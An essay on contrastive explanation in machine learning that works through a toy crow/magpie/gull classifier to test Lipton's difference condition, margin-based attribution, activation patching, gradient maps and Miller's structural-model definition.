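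One could look for a missing event in the training that produced the weights. Perhaps the classifier was trained on many photographs of black-bellied crows and none of black-bellied magpies. That difference might explain why a black belly favours crow. But it would explain how the classifier got its weights, not how this run used them. The rows of weights for crow and magpie don't have separate histories in training either, because the usual procedure adjusts the weights for all classes after each batch of photographs.

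Differences of degree also cause trouble for Lewis's rule. The glossy head adds 0.6 to the magpie score, so it seems that it would have been a cause of "magpie" if that had been the output, and the rule then excludes it. But the head adds even more to the crow score, so it makes magpie less likely to beat crow while making it more likely to beat gull. Whether the head would count as a cause of "magpie" therefore depends on the rival class, so applying Lewis's rule requires comparing scores first.

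### Methods that explain the margin

Researchers who answer contrastive questions about networks usually subtract one class's score from the other's and explain the difference, rather than look for a missing event. This avoids the arbitrary constants and takes differences of degree into account. It also makes the question reversible, as Lavelle and colleagues think a contrastive question should be. When the question is reversed, the margin of magpie over crow is −2.0, and every feature's share changes sign.

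Wang and Wang compare three ways of doing the subtraction when there are more than two classes. One subtracts the average of all the rivals' contributions, and another subtracts only those of the strongest rival. Their own method weights the rivals by a softmax that leaves out the fact, crow. For the bird in the garden, this gives magpie a weight of about 0.89 and gull about 0.11, so the belly's share is 1.61, the head's 0.57 and the tail's 0.71. These are close to the magpie figures. The weighted version explains why the classifier chose crow rather than *any* of the others, and Wang and Wang prove that for gradient methods it is equivalent to explaining the probability of crow. Explaining why it chose crow rather than magpie specifically still requires the plain margin.

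In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a network given a picture of a black-footed albatross assigns that class a probability of 0.221 and the northern fulmar 0.731. GradCAM, a standard method, marks the parts of a picture that count for or against a class. When they blurred the parts that supposedly counted against albatross, its probability fell below 0.05 instead of rising. GradCAM had computed the marks from the albatross score alone, and most of the bird mattered to both scores. When they used the weighted subtraction to mark the parts, blurring the negative ones raised the probability to 0.835.

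Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments and largely confirmed the results. They used bird photographs for which the network gave its second choice a probability above 0.1. When only the top two classes were counted, the second choice had an average probability of 0.288. Blurring everything except the parts that GradCAM marked as favouring that class raised this to 0.461, and the weighted version raised it to 0.759. But they couldn't reproduce the look of the original heatmaps, and they found errors in the published equations for one of the tests.

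Jacovi and colleagues apply the subtraction to the activations. They subtract the foil's row of weights from the fact's to get a single direction, u, and keep only the part of h that lies along it. Anything at right angles to u supports both classes equally, so they discard it. In the bird classifier, h can be a list of five ones, one for each feature, and u is then the list of magpie margins: 0, 1.5, 0.4, 0.8 and −0.7. The part of h along u is

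(u · h / u · u) × u = (2.0 / 3.54) × u, or about 0.56 × u

The beak disappears and the margin is still 2.0. But the garden now has a value of about −0.4, which, multiplied by its weight of −0.7, gives a contribution in favour of crow. Because the projection distorts each feature's share of the margin while preserving the total, we can't use it alone to determine which features mattered.

Jacovi and colleagues avoid this problem by removing a factor and measuring how far the balance between fact and foil shifts. One of their networks decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Such networks tend to rely on how many words the sentences share. When the network had chosen "follows", removing the information about shared words moved the balance by 0.433 if the foil was "neither", but by only 0.006 if the foil was "contradicts". Word overlap can therefore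 be a good explanation of why the network chose "follows" rather than "neither", but a poor explanation of why it chose "follows" rather than "contradicts". The researchers describe their approach as relative and continuous, whereas the theory they start from makes a yes-or-no selection of causes. They leave a yes-or-no version of their approach to future work.

More recent studies apply the margin to language models, where the classes are the tokens that could come next. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look at the first token where a model's answer goes wrong and subtract a better token's score from the wrong token's score. They then work backwards through the layers, dividing the difference among the activations and finally among the words of the prompt. They say the subtraction removes computation that the two tokens share and that is unrelated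 to the failure.

Suitable foils were hard to find. Tan and colleagues required that replacing the wrong token with the better one would correct the answer, and that the model had preferred the wrong token by a margin above 1. Between 17% and 41% of the failures met these conditions, depending on the benchmark. Even among these, the attributions were informative in only some cases.

The foil also has to stay the same throughout the analysis. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026), which predicts how interventions inside a language model change its scores, chooses the two tokens before making any intervention. If the foil were whichever rival scored highest, an intervention could change the foil as well as the margin. Removing something that favours magpie might leave gull as the strongest rival, and the margins before and after would then be measured against different classes.

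Visser and colleagues tested whether their ranking of concepts tracks the margin. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts moved the margin more in the expected direction than removing concepts at random. The advantage over a ranking based on one class alone was clearest for concepts that favour the foil. That makes sense, because a list of concepts that support beagle doesn't show that some of them support foxhound even more.

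These results are good evidence that the margin captures something about the choice between two classes that a single score leaves out. They don't show that Lipton's difference condition describes that choice, because a feature can account for a large share of the margin even when no event is missing from the history of the class that was not chosen.

### Which missing features count?

A birdwatcher asked why the bird looks like a crow rather than a magpie would probably say that it has no white on its wings. None of the attributions of the 2.0 margin includes this reason, because they divide the margin among features that are in the photograph. The second clause that Lavelle and colleagues added doesn't allow it either. That clause lets us cite something missing from the history of the fact only if it is present in the history of not-Q, and this run contains no wing patch, whichever score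 we follow.

The missing patch still seems relevant, since it would have lowered the margin by 3.5 and made the output magpie. But many other things that were not in the picture would also have made the output magpie, such as a real magpie in the foreground, a sticker of one on the fence, or a faint pattern in the pixels that no human would notice. If we ignore the constants, any activations with a negative total along u put magpie ahead of crow, and this covers half of all the directions h could take.

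Too many absences can seem to explain an outcome, which Lavelle and colleagues call the many absences problem. Clover left the milk out of the fridge and it spoiled. It would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, but nobody would blame her. Lewis was willing to say that we are alive now because there is no nerve gas in the room, and that we don't mention this only because it is usually irrelevant. Lavelle and colleagues think this view counts far too many absences as explanations. They hold that an absence explains an outcome only relative to a particular foil, and that the presence of the same thing must explain the foil when the question is reversed. If the foil is a morning on which Clover tidies up as usual, only her omission qualifies.

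The reversal test is less help with a classifier. "Because of the white patch" is a good answer to why another bird was classified as a magpie rather than a crow, but "because of the faint pattern" would be equally good if somebody had added the pattern. To choose between them, we need to know which way of getting "magpie" the asker has in mind. The usual assumption of Lavelle and colleagues, that things would have gone on much as before, works in the milk example. But for an image network, the smallest change that produces "magpie" may well be the faint pattern, which almost nobody asking the question is thinking of.

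Some methods avoid the problem by getting the foil's history from elsewhere. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) looks for the most similar image from the other class, discards the concepts that appear in both classes, and reports which of the remaining concepts the image contains and which it lacks. The list of missing concepts is short because it comes from a limited set. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which translates Lipton's rule into a formal logic, uses a hypothesis about what would have made the foil true.

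We can also change what an attribution treats as absence. Visser and colleagues measure each concept against a baseline of zero, which stands for the absence of every concept. But a bird without a black belly still has a belly, perhaps a white one, which might favour magpie. Suppose the baseline for the bird in the garden is instead the same photograph with a white wing patch. The margin for that photograph is −1.5, which leaves a difference of 3.5 to explain. The missing patch accounts for all of it, and the belly, head and tail account for none, because they are the same in both photographs. With a baseline of zero, the belly had the largest share and the patch had none. The difference condition now works as well as it did for Smith and Jones, but it depends on a photograph that the classifier never received in the original run.

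## Can a second run stand in for the foil's history?

We can give the classifier a second photograph, which provides the two actual instances that Lipton's rule needs. We can't rerun Smith's life without syphilis, but we can run the bird classifier on many photographs with the same weights. The second photograph could be a real one of a magpie or an edited version of the crow photograph. We could also keep the original photograph and either replace some of the network's internal numbers with those from another run or change its weights. These options hold different things fixed, and not all of them explain why the classifier labeled this photograph crow rather than magpie.

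### A real magpie

Suppose someone photographs a magpie in the same garden. The picture shows a beak, a glossy head and a white wing patch, but no black belly or short tail. With the weights from the original table, crow scores 1.8, magpie 5.6 and gull 1.7, so the classifier outputs magpie.

Lipton's rule now works about as smoothly as it did for Smith and Jones. The crow's black belly and short tail helped produce "crow", and nothing in the magpie photograph corresponds to them. The white patch is only in the magpie photograph, so it qualifies under the clause Lavelle and colleagues added. The beak, head and garden are in both photographs, so they are excluded. Crow's margin over magpie is 2.0 in one run and −3.8 in the other, and the three differences account for the whole 5.8 gap: the patch for 3.5, the belly for 1.5 and the tail for 0.8.

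It is less clear that this explains the output for the crow photograph. Lipton treated Jones as a surrogate for a Smith who stayed healthy, and we can make this explicit by asking why Smith has paresis rather than being free of it, as Jones is. These two outcomes exclude each other, and Jones serves only to describe one of them. If the magpie photograph plays the same part, it is useful only to the extent that we can learn from its differences what would have happened to the crow photograph.

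A blog post from the University of Turku, *Different Senses of “Contrastive Explanation”*, turns this into a test. The writer's friend bought a house and the writer did not. The friend has a well-paid job and black shoes, while the writer is a philosopher with red shoes. The jobs explain the difference, because the friend would not have bought a house on a philosopher's income. The shoes don't, because she would still have bought it if her shoes had been red. On this view, comparing two actual outcomes can suggest an explanation, but whether it is right depends on a counterfactual about one of them.

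For the birds, this test is stricter than Lipton's rule. His rule already excludes shoe colour, since it caused nothing, but it accepts the black belly, which helped to cause the label "crow" and has no counterpart in the magpie photograph. The belly fails this test because the classifier would still have labelled the first bird a crow without it. The short tail fails for the same reason. The white patch passes, and so do the belly and tail together.

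The answer also depends on which second photograph we pick. Suppose we pick one of the same crow behind a low hedge that hides its belly and tail. The classifier can use only the beak, the head and the garden. It scores crow 2.8, magpie 3.1 and gull 1.2, so it wrongly outputs magpie. The original photograph differs from this one in showing the belly and tail. The white patch is not a difference, because neither picture has one. Someone who asks "why crow rather than magpie?" has chosen a class as the foil without specifying whether to compare the original with the magpie on the lawn or the crow behind the hedge.

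Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, makes the more basic objection that the case of Smith and Jones isn't a contrast between a fact and a foil. He splits it into two questions: why did Smith get paresis rather than not getting it, and why did Jones not get it rather than getting it? He calls this a contrast of parallels. The two cases have the same possible outcomes, a different outcome occurs in each, and the same generalisation explains both. Setting aside the fact that few people with syphilis develop paresis, he uses the generalisation that people with untreated syphilis, and no others, get paresis. We have to apply it to each man separately.

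An ordinary contrast needs only one application of a generalisation. To explain why Jones rather than Smith won first prize in an essay competition, we apply the generalisation that the best essay wins to the fact that Jones's essay was better than Smith's. Gijsbers adds that the alternatives in an ordinary contrast must exclude each other. Asking why Adam ate the apple rather than wearing a red sweater makes sense only if he could not have done both. The outcomes in a contrast of parallels are always compatible.

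The crow and magpie photographs meet his definition almost exactly. Either run could have ended in crow, magpie or gull. They ended differently, and one generalisation, that the largest score wins, explains both results. We apply it independently to 4.3, 2.3 and 0.2 and to 1.8, 5.6 and 1.7. The question about the crow photograph alone is more like the essay prize, because we apply the generalisation only once, to one set of scores. If Gijsbers is right, the magpie run is the history of a second fact, so the foil still has no history.

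He does seem right about the structure of the question, and this gives the comparison a use of its own. Someone who took two pictures of one bird a second apart, and got crow for one and magpie for the other, wants to know about both, and neither picture stands in for anything else. But if the question is only about the first picture, we no longer need the second once we know how the classifier would have labelled the first with a white patch added or the belly and tail removed. We can find that out by changing the picture, whereas we could only guess how things would have gone with Smith.

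### The same photograph, edited

Comparing a photograph with an edited copy comes close to Lipton's ideal of comparing a case with itself. Everything outside the edit stays the same, so we don't have to hope that the two cases are similar enough. The corresponding event is also clear, since it is whatever occupies the same place in the other version.

| Edit | Crow | Magpie | Gull | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
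| None | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.2 | Crow |
| Add white wing patch | 3.3 | 4.8 | 0.7 | Magpie |
| Remove belly | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 | Crow |
| Remove belly and tail | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.2 | Magpie |
| Remove belly and head | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 | Gull |
| Remove belly, tail and garden | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | Crow |

Removing the belly and the head changes the output from crow to gull. Together, these two features therefore help to explain why the classifier chose crow rather than gull, but not why it chose crow rather than magpie, since crow still scores 0.1 higher than magpie without them. Someone who checked only that the output was no longer crow would wrongly conclude that they explain the choice of crow over magpie. The table also shows that a test based on the output is crude. It doesn't count the belly and head as an explanation of that choice, even though removing them cuts crow's margin over magpie from 2.0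 to 0.1, but it does count the belly and tail, whose removal cuts the margin to −0.3.

An edit that does produce magpie has what Lipton regarded as a main advantage of contrastive explanation, which he called "sufficiency on the cheap". A complete deduction of the output would have to list every feature and every weight. With the edit, we can take all of these as given except the patch, which is then enough to determine the output.

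However, the result can depend on conditions we take for granted. Removing the belly and tail gives magpie only because the garden also favours magpie. Against a neutral background, the output would still be crow. The white patch gives magpie with or without the garden. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, argues that causes generally make better explanations if they would still have their effect across a wider range of circumstances. By that standard, the patch is a better explanation than the belly and tail, even though it was not in the original photograph.

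But the patch changes the output without changing any of the features that produced the original one. The belly, tail and head favour crow as much as before. Someone who tried only this edit would learn one way to get "magpie" but not that the belly had mattered.

McDonnell describes a more troubling case of a hidden cause. A system refuses someone a loan, and the bank explains that their employment contract is too short. But the system learned from biased records and would have refused them even with a longer contract, because of their ethnicity. He compares this to a familiar puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw explains why the window broke at that moment rather than slightly later, but not why it broke rather than staying whole.

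McDonnell thinks that a contrastive question can expose the problem with the loan. If we ask why the system refused the applicant rather than accepting them, the short contract is not a sufficient answer, because a longer contract alone would not have led to acceptance. We would have to change the applicant's ethnicity as well. Similarly, removing either the belly or the tail alone leaves the output at crow, so we have to try removing both together. Testing every combination of removals is easy with five features, which allow 31, but fifty features allow more than a thousand trillion.

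Trying edits until one succeeds would not always reveal the hidden cause. Suppose we alter the example so that the system refuses people with short contracts only if they belong to a certain ethnic group. Lengthening the contract now gets the applicant the loan, so the search may stop there. But changing the applicant's ethnicity would also have got them the loan, and a court would surely want to know this. Lipton's rule doesn't help, because it leaves out whatever the two cases share, and the applicant's ethnicity is the same before and after the edit. To find the effect of ethnicity, we need to compare the applicant with someone from a different group who also has a short contract.

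An edited run can establish that the classifier would have labelled the photograph a magpie if the photograph had been different in a certain way, but it doesn't establish how the photograph would have differed if the classifier had labelled it a magpie. A claim about the latter is a backward counterfactual, and several edits are candidates for the difference.

### Numbers copied from another run

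Researchers who study the inside of networks often leave the input alone and change an activation in one of the layers, usually by activation patching, which overwrites it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for people outside the field, explains patching with a language model and three runs. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model continues with "Paris", and given "The Colosseum is in", it continues with "Rome". In the third run, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces its activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to bring about the change in this setting. Researchers repeat the third run for many layers and positions.

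Comparing two runs gives a clear meaning to "corresponding event", which Lipton leaves undefined. Each activation corresponds to the activation at the same position in the network in the other run. We therefore don't have to choose how to describe an event before finding its counterpart, as we would if we had to decide whether a letter from Monash counts as an invitation or as a letter from Australia.

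Activations at the same location in two runs don't necessarily carry similar information, though. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied the technique to vision networks that count the objects in an image. The measure was a margin, the score for "2" minus the score for "1". Copying a middle-layer activation from the position of one object in a two-object image to the corresponding position in a one-object image changed the prediction from 1 to 2. Copying in the opposite direction changed it from 2 to 1. So by the middle layers, the activation at an object's position evidently carried information about the number of objects in the image as well as about that object.

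A margin is a better measure here than the output alone because it can show that a feature contributed to the difference even when changing that feature leaves the output the same. In the bird classifier, we can treat each feature as an activation that is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. If we copy the belly's 0 from the magpie run into the crow run, the output is still crow, but the margin falls from 2.0 to 0.5.

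*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), on how models that combine vision and language read values from bar charts, turns the margin into a proportion. It compares an original run with a counterfactual run that has a different correct answer, and copies activations from the original into the counterfactual run. The proportion is:

R = (margin after copying − counterfactual margin) / (original margin − counterfactual margin)

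R is 1 if the copied activations restore the entire difference between the runs and 0 if they restore none of it. Here the crow photograph is the original and the magpie on the lawn is the counterfactual. Copying the wing's activation of 0 from the crow run into the magpie run raises the margin from −3.8 to −0.3, so R is 3.5 / 5.8, or about 0.60. R is 0.26 for the belly and 0.14 for the tail.

The direction of copying doesn't affect these proportions, because the bird classifier only adds, but it does affect the output. Copying the wing's value from the magpie run into the crow run makes the classifier output magpie. Copying it from the crow run into the magpie run doesn't make the classifier output crow, because the magpie still lacks a black belly and a short tail. If we go by the output, the wing alone can therefore explain why the first photograph was classified as crow rather than magpie,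 but not why the second was classified as magpie rather than crow. Anyone who wants to explain the crow run should copy into the crow run.

A more serious worry is that the third run puts the network into a mixed state that no photograph would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses a small artificial circuit to show how this can mislead. The circuit feeds four numbers to three units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The circuit then adds the three outputs, and a total above 0 means class A.

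| State | Four numbers | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Natural B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, plus the average difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |

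The last row comes from a variant of the technique that adds the average difference between the classes instead of copying from a single run. This changes the class from B to A, as intended, but entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The units that normally produce class A do nothing. A researcher who looked only at the total would wrongly believe they had found how the circuit recognises class A.

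Plain copying can also activate unit 3. If we take the first natural A state and copy in the second number from the other natural A state, we get 1, 1, 1, 0. Unit 3 then outputs 1 and the total rises to 2.0, four times the largest natural total, even though both numbers in the mixture came from ordinary runs.

The circuit shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in trained networks. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining models that score other models' answers, warns that patching can push activations outside their usual range, especially when it replaces them with zeros. Copying an entire layer would avoid any mixture, but the later layers would then reproduce the rest of the other run, and we would learn nothing about which activations mattered.

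A mixed run also resembles the small miracles Lewis used to imagine alternative events. The early layers do exactly what they did for the crow, and then a number changes without any cause inside the network. Lipton preferred to keep the laws and let the past vary, as we do when we edit the photograph and let every layer respond.

### The same photograph with different weights

We can also keep the photograph and ask what would have to change in the classifier. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* does this for a picture of a spoonbill that a network classified correctly. To explain why the network chose spoonbill rather than flamingo, the paper uses a hypothetical second network that would classify the same picture as a flamingo, and measures the change that would turn the actual network into the hypothetical one.

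The measurement uses the gradient of the loss function from training. The loss is higher when the network gives the correct class a lower probability, and the gradient shows how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. The paper computes this gradient with "flamingo" in place of the correct class and turns it into a heat map. The map highlights the spoonbill's neck; a flamingo's would be longer and S-shaped. An ordinary map for "why spoonbill?" highlights the body's shape and colour, which flamingos share.

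This procedure does not change any weights, and the network never outputs "flamingo", so there is no second run that could contain a corresponding event. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) say in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* that their interventions use the network's own notion of the classes and do not manipulate data to test for causes.

We can carry out the change for the bird classifier, with magpie as the target. The gradient for a weight is its feature's activation multiplied by the probability of the weight's class, or by that probability minus 1 if the class is magpie. All five features have an activation of 1, so the gradient is about 0.87 for every crow weight, −0.88 for every magpie weight and 0.01 for every gull weight. Subtracting a little under a quarter of the gradient lowers each crow weight by 0.2 and raises each magpie weight by 0.2. Each feature's share of the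 margin then drops by 0.4, which across five features reduces the margin from 2.0 to 0. A slightly larger step would make the classifier label the same photograph magpie.

The resulting classifier is odd because a beak, which had been neutral, now favours magpie by 0.4, while the black belly still favours crow by 1.1. The weights of all the features in the photograph changed by the same amount, so the change doesn't show what made the difference between crow and magpie.

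The heat map does better because it sends the gradient back through the existing weights to the activations. In the bird classifier this gives 1.29 for the belly, 0.71 for the tail, 0.32 for the head, −0.61 for the garden and 0 for the beak. These values are close to the shares of the margin (1.5, 0.8, 0.4, −0.7 and 0), though slightly smaller in magnitude. So for this classifier, at least, the method essentially divides the margin of a single run, and the imagined second network adds little.

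The maps in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* often vary little with the foil. For a picture of a bull-mastiff, the paper calculated maps for all 999 other ImageNet classes, and most of them highlighted the dog's face, whether the foil was a golf ball or a minibus. The map for boxer, a similar breed, highlighted the snout. With bull-mastiff itself as the target, the map highlighted a cat elsewhere in the picture, whose presence kept the network from being completely confident.

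That last case shows that the gradient is the next step training would take if somebody supplied the picture with a given label. For a foil, it describes a possible future in which the network learns to call this bird a flamingo, and gives no evidence about the network's past.

The second run can also use an earlier version of the model, if someone has kept its weights. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) compares a language model before and after tuning on human preferences. It gives both versions the same text, copies one layer's activations from one version to the other, and measures the effect on how strongly the model favours a preferred answer over a rejected one. Since the input is the same in both runs, the difference between them comes from training.

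Suppose, similarly, that an earlier version of the bird classifier labelled our photograph magpie, and that the classifier has since trained on a batch of crow photographs taken in gardens. Lipton's rule applies, because the batch is among the causes of the current version's output and has no counterpart in the earlier version's history. Someone who maintains the classifier may want this answer, but it explains why the new version outputs crow when the old one output magpie. That is again one of Gijsbers's contrasts of parallels, here between two versions instead of two men.

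Showing that the batch made the difference would require training the classifier again without it, from the same starting weights and with the other photographs in the same order. Each candidate cause would need its own training run, whereas testing an edit to the photograph takes only one more pass through the network.

For the question about this one photograph, the edited version comes closest to giving the foil a history, because the bird and the weights are the same and the run can actually end in "magpie". But we supply that history ourselves when we choose the edit.

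| Second case | What differs | What stays fixed | Does the classifier output magpie? | Corresponding event | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real photograph that comes out as magpie | Whatever differs between the pictures | The weights, and any features the pictures share | Yes | The same feature in the other picture | Why crow for this photograph and magpie for that one? |
| The same photograph, edited | The edited feature | The weights and the rest of the picture | With some edits; others give crow or gull | What occupies the same place before and after the edit | What change to this photograph would have given magpie rather than crow? |
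| The same photograph, with activations copied from a magpie run | The copied activations and everything computed from them | The photograph, the weights and the earlier layers | In the magpie run, yes; in the mixed run, sometimes | The activation at the same layer and position | Which activations carry the difference between the two runs? |
| The same photograph, with a gradient towards magpie | Nothing, since there is no second run | Everything | No | None | Which parts of this photograph count against magpie? |
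| The same photograph, given to an earlier version of the classifier | The weights and the training behind them | The photograph | If the earlier version did so | A stage of training that only one version went through | Why does this version output crow when that one output magpie? |

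## Can the difference condition be turned into a formal test?

An edited photograph can supply a causal history for the class "magpie", but somebody has to choose the edit. A formal version of Lipton's difference condition would have to specify which edits are relevant and which of the resulting differences belong in the answer. Miller knows of only one general attempt before his own, by Kean in 1998, which used propositional logic to work out why P occurred instead of Q. For one type of question, Kean's answer consists of the propositions that P requires and Q doesn't. For another, it follows the difference condition and names both the causes of P and the causes of Q that were not true. But Kean's model describes someone who doesn't yet know why P happened and looks for the assumptions that would best explain it. With a classifier, the weights are already available, and the difficulty is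 deciding what to select from them to explain the result to someone else.

Miller's own account extends a definition of causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It assumes that the explainer already knows all the causes. It appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in a journal in 2021, under the same main title as Lipton's article, *Contrastive Explanation*.

### Miller's conditions

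A structural model consists of variables and equations. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that computes its value from the rest. A model M together with a set of outside values u is a situation, written (M, u). We intervene on a variable when we set it to a value we choose, regardless of its equation, and recompute the variables that depend on it. Editing a photograph and running the classifier again is an intervention.

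The bird classifier can be modelled with seven variables, one for the output and one for each of the six features, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, a set of feature values is an actual cause of "crow" if changing them all would have changed the output and changing only some of them would not. The definition also lets us hold other variables fixed during the change, but that makes no difference here. The absence of a white wing patch is an actual cause by itself. The belly and tail together are another, since removing both gives "magpie". The belly and head are a third, since removing both gives "gull". Miller calls any part of an actual cause a partial cause, so the belly, tail and head are partial causes of "crow", while the beak and the garden are not.

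Write φ for the fact and ψ for the foil. Miller's answer to "why φ rather than ψ?" is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where X is one or more variables, x their actual values and y some other values. The pair has to meet five conditions. (The sign ⊨ means that what follows is true in the situation, and ¬ means "not".)

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | X = x is a partial cause of φ in (M, u) | The actual values helped to bring about the fact |
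| CC2 | (M, u) ⊨ ¬ψ | The foil did not occur |
| CC3 | For some non-empty set of variables W and values w, X = y is a partial cause of ψ in (M with W set to w, u) | In some situation that the model allows, the other values would help to bring about the foil |
| CC4 | (X = x) ∩ (X = y) = ∅ | No variable in X has the same value on both sides |
| CC5 | No larger set than X, containing X, satisfies CC1 to CC4 | Nothing more can be added to the pair |

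CC4 is Miller's version of the difference condition. He also gives a simpler definition for cases where both events occurred, one in (M, u) and the other in (M, u′). The distinction between these cases and those where only one event occurred comes from the philosopher Petri Ylikoski. In the simpler definition, X = x must be a partial cause of the fact in the first situation, and X = y must be a partial cause of the other event in the second. CC4 and CC5 are unchanged, and the other event doesn't have to be imagined because it occurred.

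Miller's example is a toy classifier of arthropods, which outputs "unknown" for any combination of features not listed here.

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose the classifier outputs "bee" and someone asks why it didn't output "fly". All five features are causes of "bee", because changing any one of them would change the output. In the hypothetical situation where the output is "fly", all five are causes of that output too. Both cases have six legs and five compound eyes, so CC4 removes those features. This leaves the pairs ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨four wings, two wings⟩. Neither change is enough alone, since a stingless creature with four wings is classified as "unknown". The full answer is therefore that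 the creature has a stinger and four wings rather than no stinger and two wings. The answer is the same if we ask instead about two actual images, one of a bee and one of a fly.

### Which features of the bird pass?

The bird classifier's six features allow only 64 combinations, so we can check by hand whether each feature meets Miller's conditions, though the answer depends on the foil.

| Feature of the bird in the garden | Partial cause of "crow"? | In the answer if the foil is magpie? | In the answer if the foil is gull? |
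|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | No | No | No |
| Black belly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glossy black head | Yes | No | Yes |
| Short tail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Garden background | No | No | No |
| No white wing patch | Yes | Yes | No |

This result is good in several ways. The answer for magpie includes the missing wing patch, which a birdwatcher would mention first. It leaves out the garden, which affects the margin, because the garden counted against crow. CC3 also excludes the head, which is a cause of "crow" only because removing it along with the belly gives "gull". The conditions refer only to features and outputs, so the constant shifts that Wang and Wang describe don't change any entry.

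The beak is excluded for a different reason from the bee's legs. Changing the number of legs would have changed the output, so the legs are a cause that both sides share. The beak never affects the output, so it fails CC1 before CC4 applies.

The test also has drawbacks. The head contributes 0.4 to the margin over magpie, but the test ignores it because, exact ties aside, it never decides between crow and magpie, whatever the other features are. The belly and the tail both pass, but the result doesn't show that one contributes nearly twice as much as the other. The answer can also be longer than necessary. Miller informally introduces his definition as the minimum number of changes that would make the foil true, but CC5 requires the answer to include as much as possible. The answer about magpies therefore lists the patch, the belly and the tail, although adding the patch would be enough.

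### How much of Lipton's rule is left?

The main feature Miller keeps from Lipton's condition is that it excludes causes shared by the fact and the foil. Miller also fills some gaps in the original wording. Lipton referred to the absence of a corresponding event, whereas Miller cites a different value of the same variable, such as a fly having two wings instead of four. Either value can be the actual one, so an answer can cite something missing from the fact's side, as Lavelle and colleagues wanted. Lipton had also wondered whether the missing event must be one that would have caused the foil. CC3 requires that it would, at least in some situation.

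Miller, however, drops the actual history of not-Q. He defines an event's history as the situation in which we evaluate it, so with one photograph the fact and the foil's absence again share one history. He instead compares the actual situation with a hypothetical one in which the foil occurs, which is closer to Lewis than to Lipton.

Lewis's invitations show what this changes. Suppose he goes to Monash if Monash invites him, otherwise to Oxford if Oxford does, and otherwise stays at home. Both universities invite him and he goes to Monash. Without the Monash invitation he would have gone to Oxford, so ⟨Monash invites, Monash doesn't⟩ satisfies all five conditions, and the invitation explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton held that it doesn't explain this, since Oxford invited him too. Miller's definition compares the Monash invitation with its absence, while Lipton compared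 it with an invitation from Oxford. A defender of Miller's definition could reply that on these assumptions the Monash invitation did make the difference. That seems fair, but it is a different rule from Lipton's.

If only Monash invites Lewis, the answer is the same pair. It leaves out the lack of an Oxford invitation, which is half of what Lipton would cite, because that lack did not cause Lewis to go to Monash. This omission also causes trouble for a theorem of Miller's, according to which making the changes in all the pairs together should produce the foil. The only change listed is removing the Monash invitation, and that leaves Lewis at home. In the proof, Miller checks further changes that might be needed against CC3, CC4 and CC5, but not against CC1, the condition that excludes the Oxford invitation.

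The loss matters less for a classifier, because a run on one photograph involves only one belly, and nothing in it corresponds to Oxford's letter. But this means Miller's definition suits the case partly because it drops the comparison that distinguished Lipton's rule from Lewis's.

### Correlations, pixels and activations

Miller says that structural models can represent classifiers that have learned only correlations. An animal's genes make it a spider, but in a model of the classifier, the animal's eight legs help to cause the output. It is right to treat the legs as a cause here, just as it was right to treat the shadow as a cause in the program that calculates flagpole heights from shadows.

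The explanation is right only if the variables in the model are the ones the classifier uses. The arthropod table lists facts about animals and is also, by stipulation, a complete description of how the classifier works. For a trained network, facts about the animals don't tell us how the classifier works. If the network recognises beetles by the leaves they sit on, a model with a variable for legs will still yield a pair of leg counts, but they will have nothing to do with the output. The five conditions can't rule this out, because they take the model as given. A real image network also has no "unknown" output for a bee without a stinger. It has to choose some class, and its choice for an animal nobody has photographed may be accidental.

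Using the pixels themselves as the variables would avoid a wrong choice of features, but the definition's answers would be of little use. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has about 150,000 numbers. CC4 removes a bee's six legs because everything that the classifier calls a fly has six legs. But hardly any pixel has a value that every picture classified as magpie must share, so CC4 would remove almost nothing. CC3 accepts any situation that the model allows, however strange, so the faint pattern that turns a crow into a "magpie" would qualify along with a white wing patch. Activations have the same problem. They are usually long decimals that almost never match exactly in two runs, so two photographs with the same beak would still differ at nearly every position.

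Grouping the numbers helps, for example into "wing patch present" and "wing patch absent", or into ranges whose values count as the same. But whoever chooses the groups has made most of the selection before anyone applies the definition.

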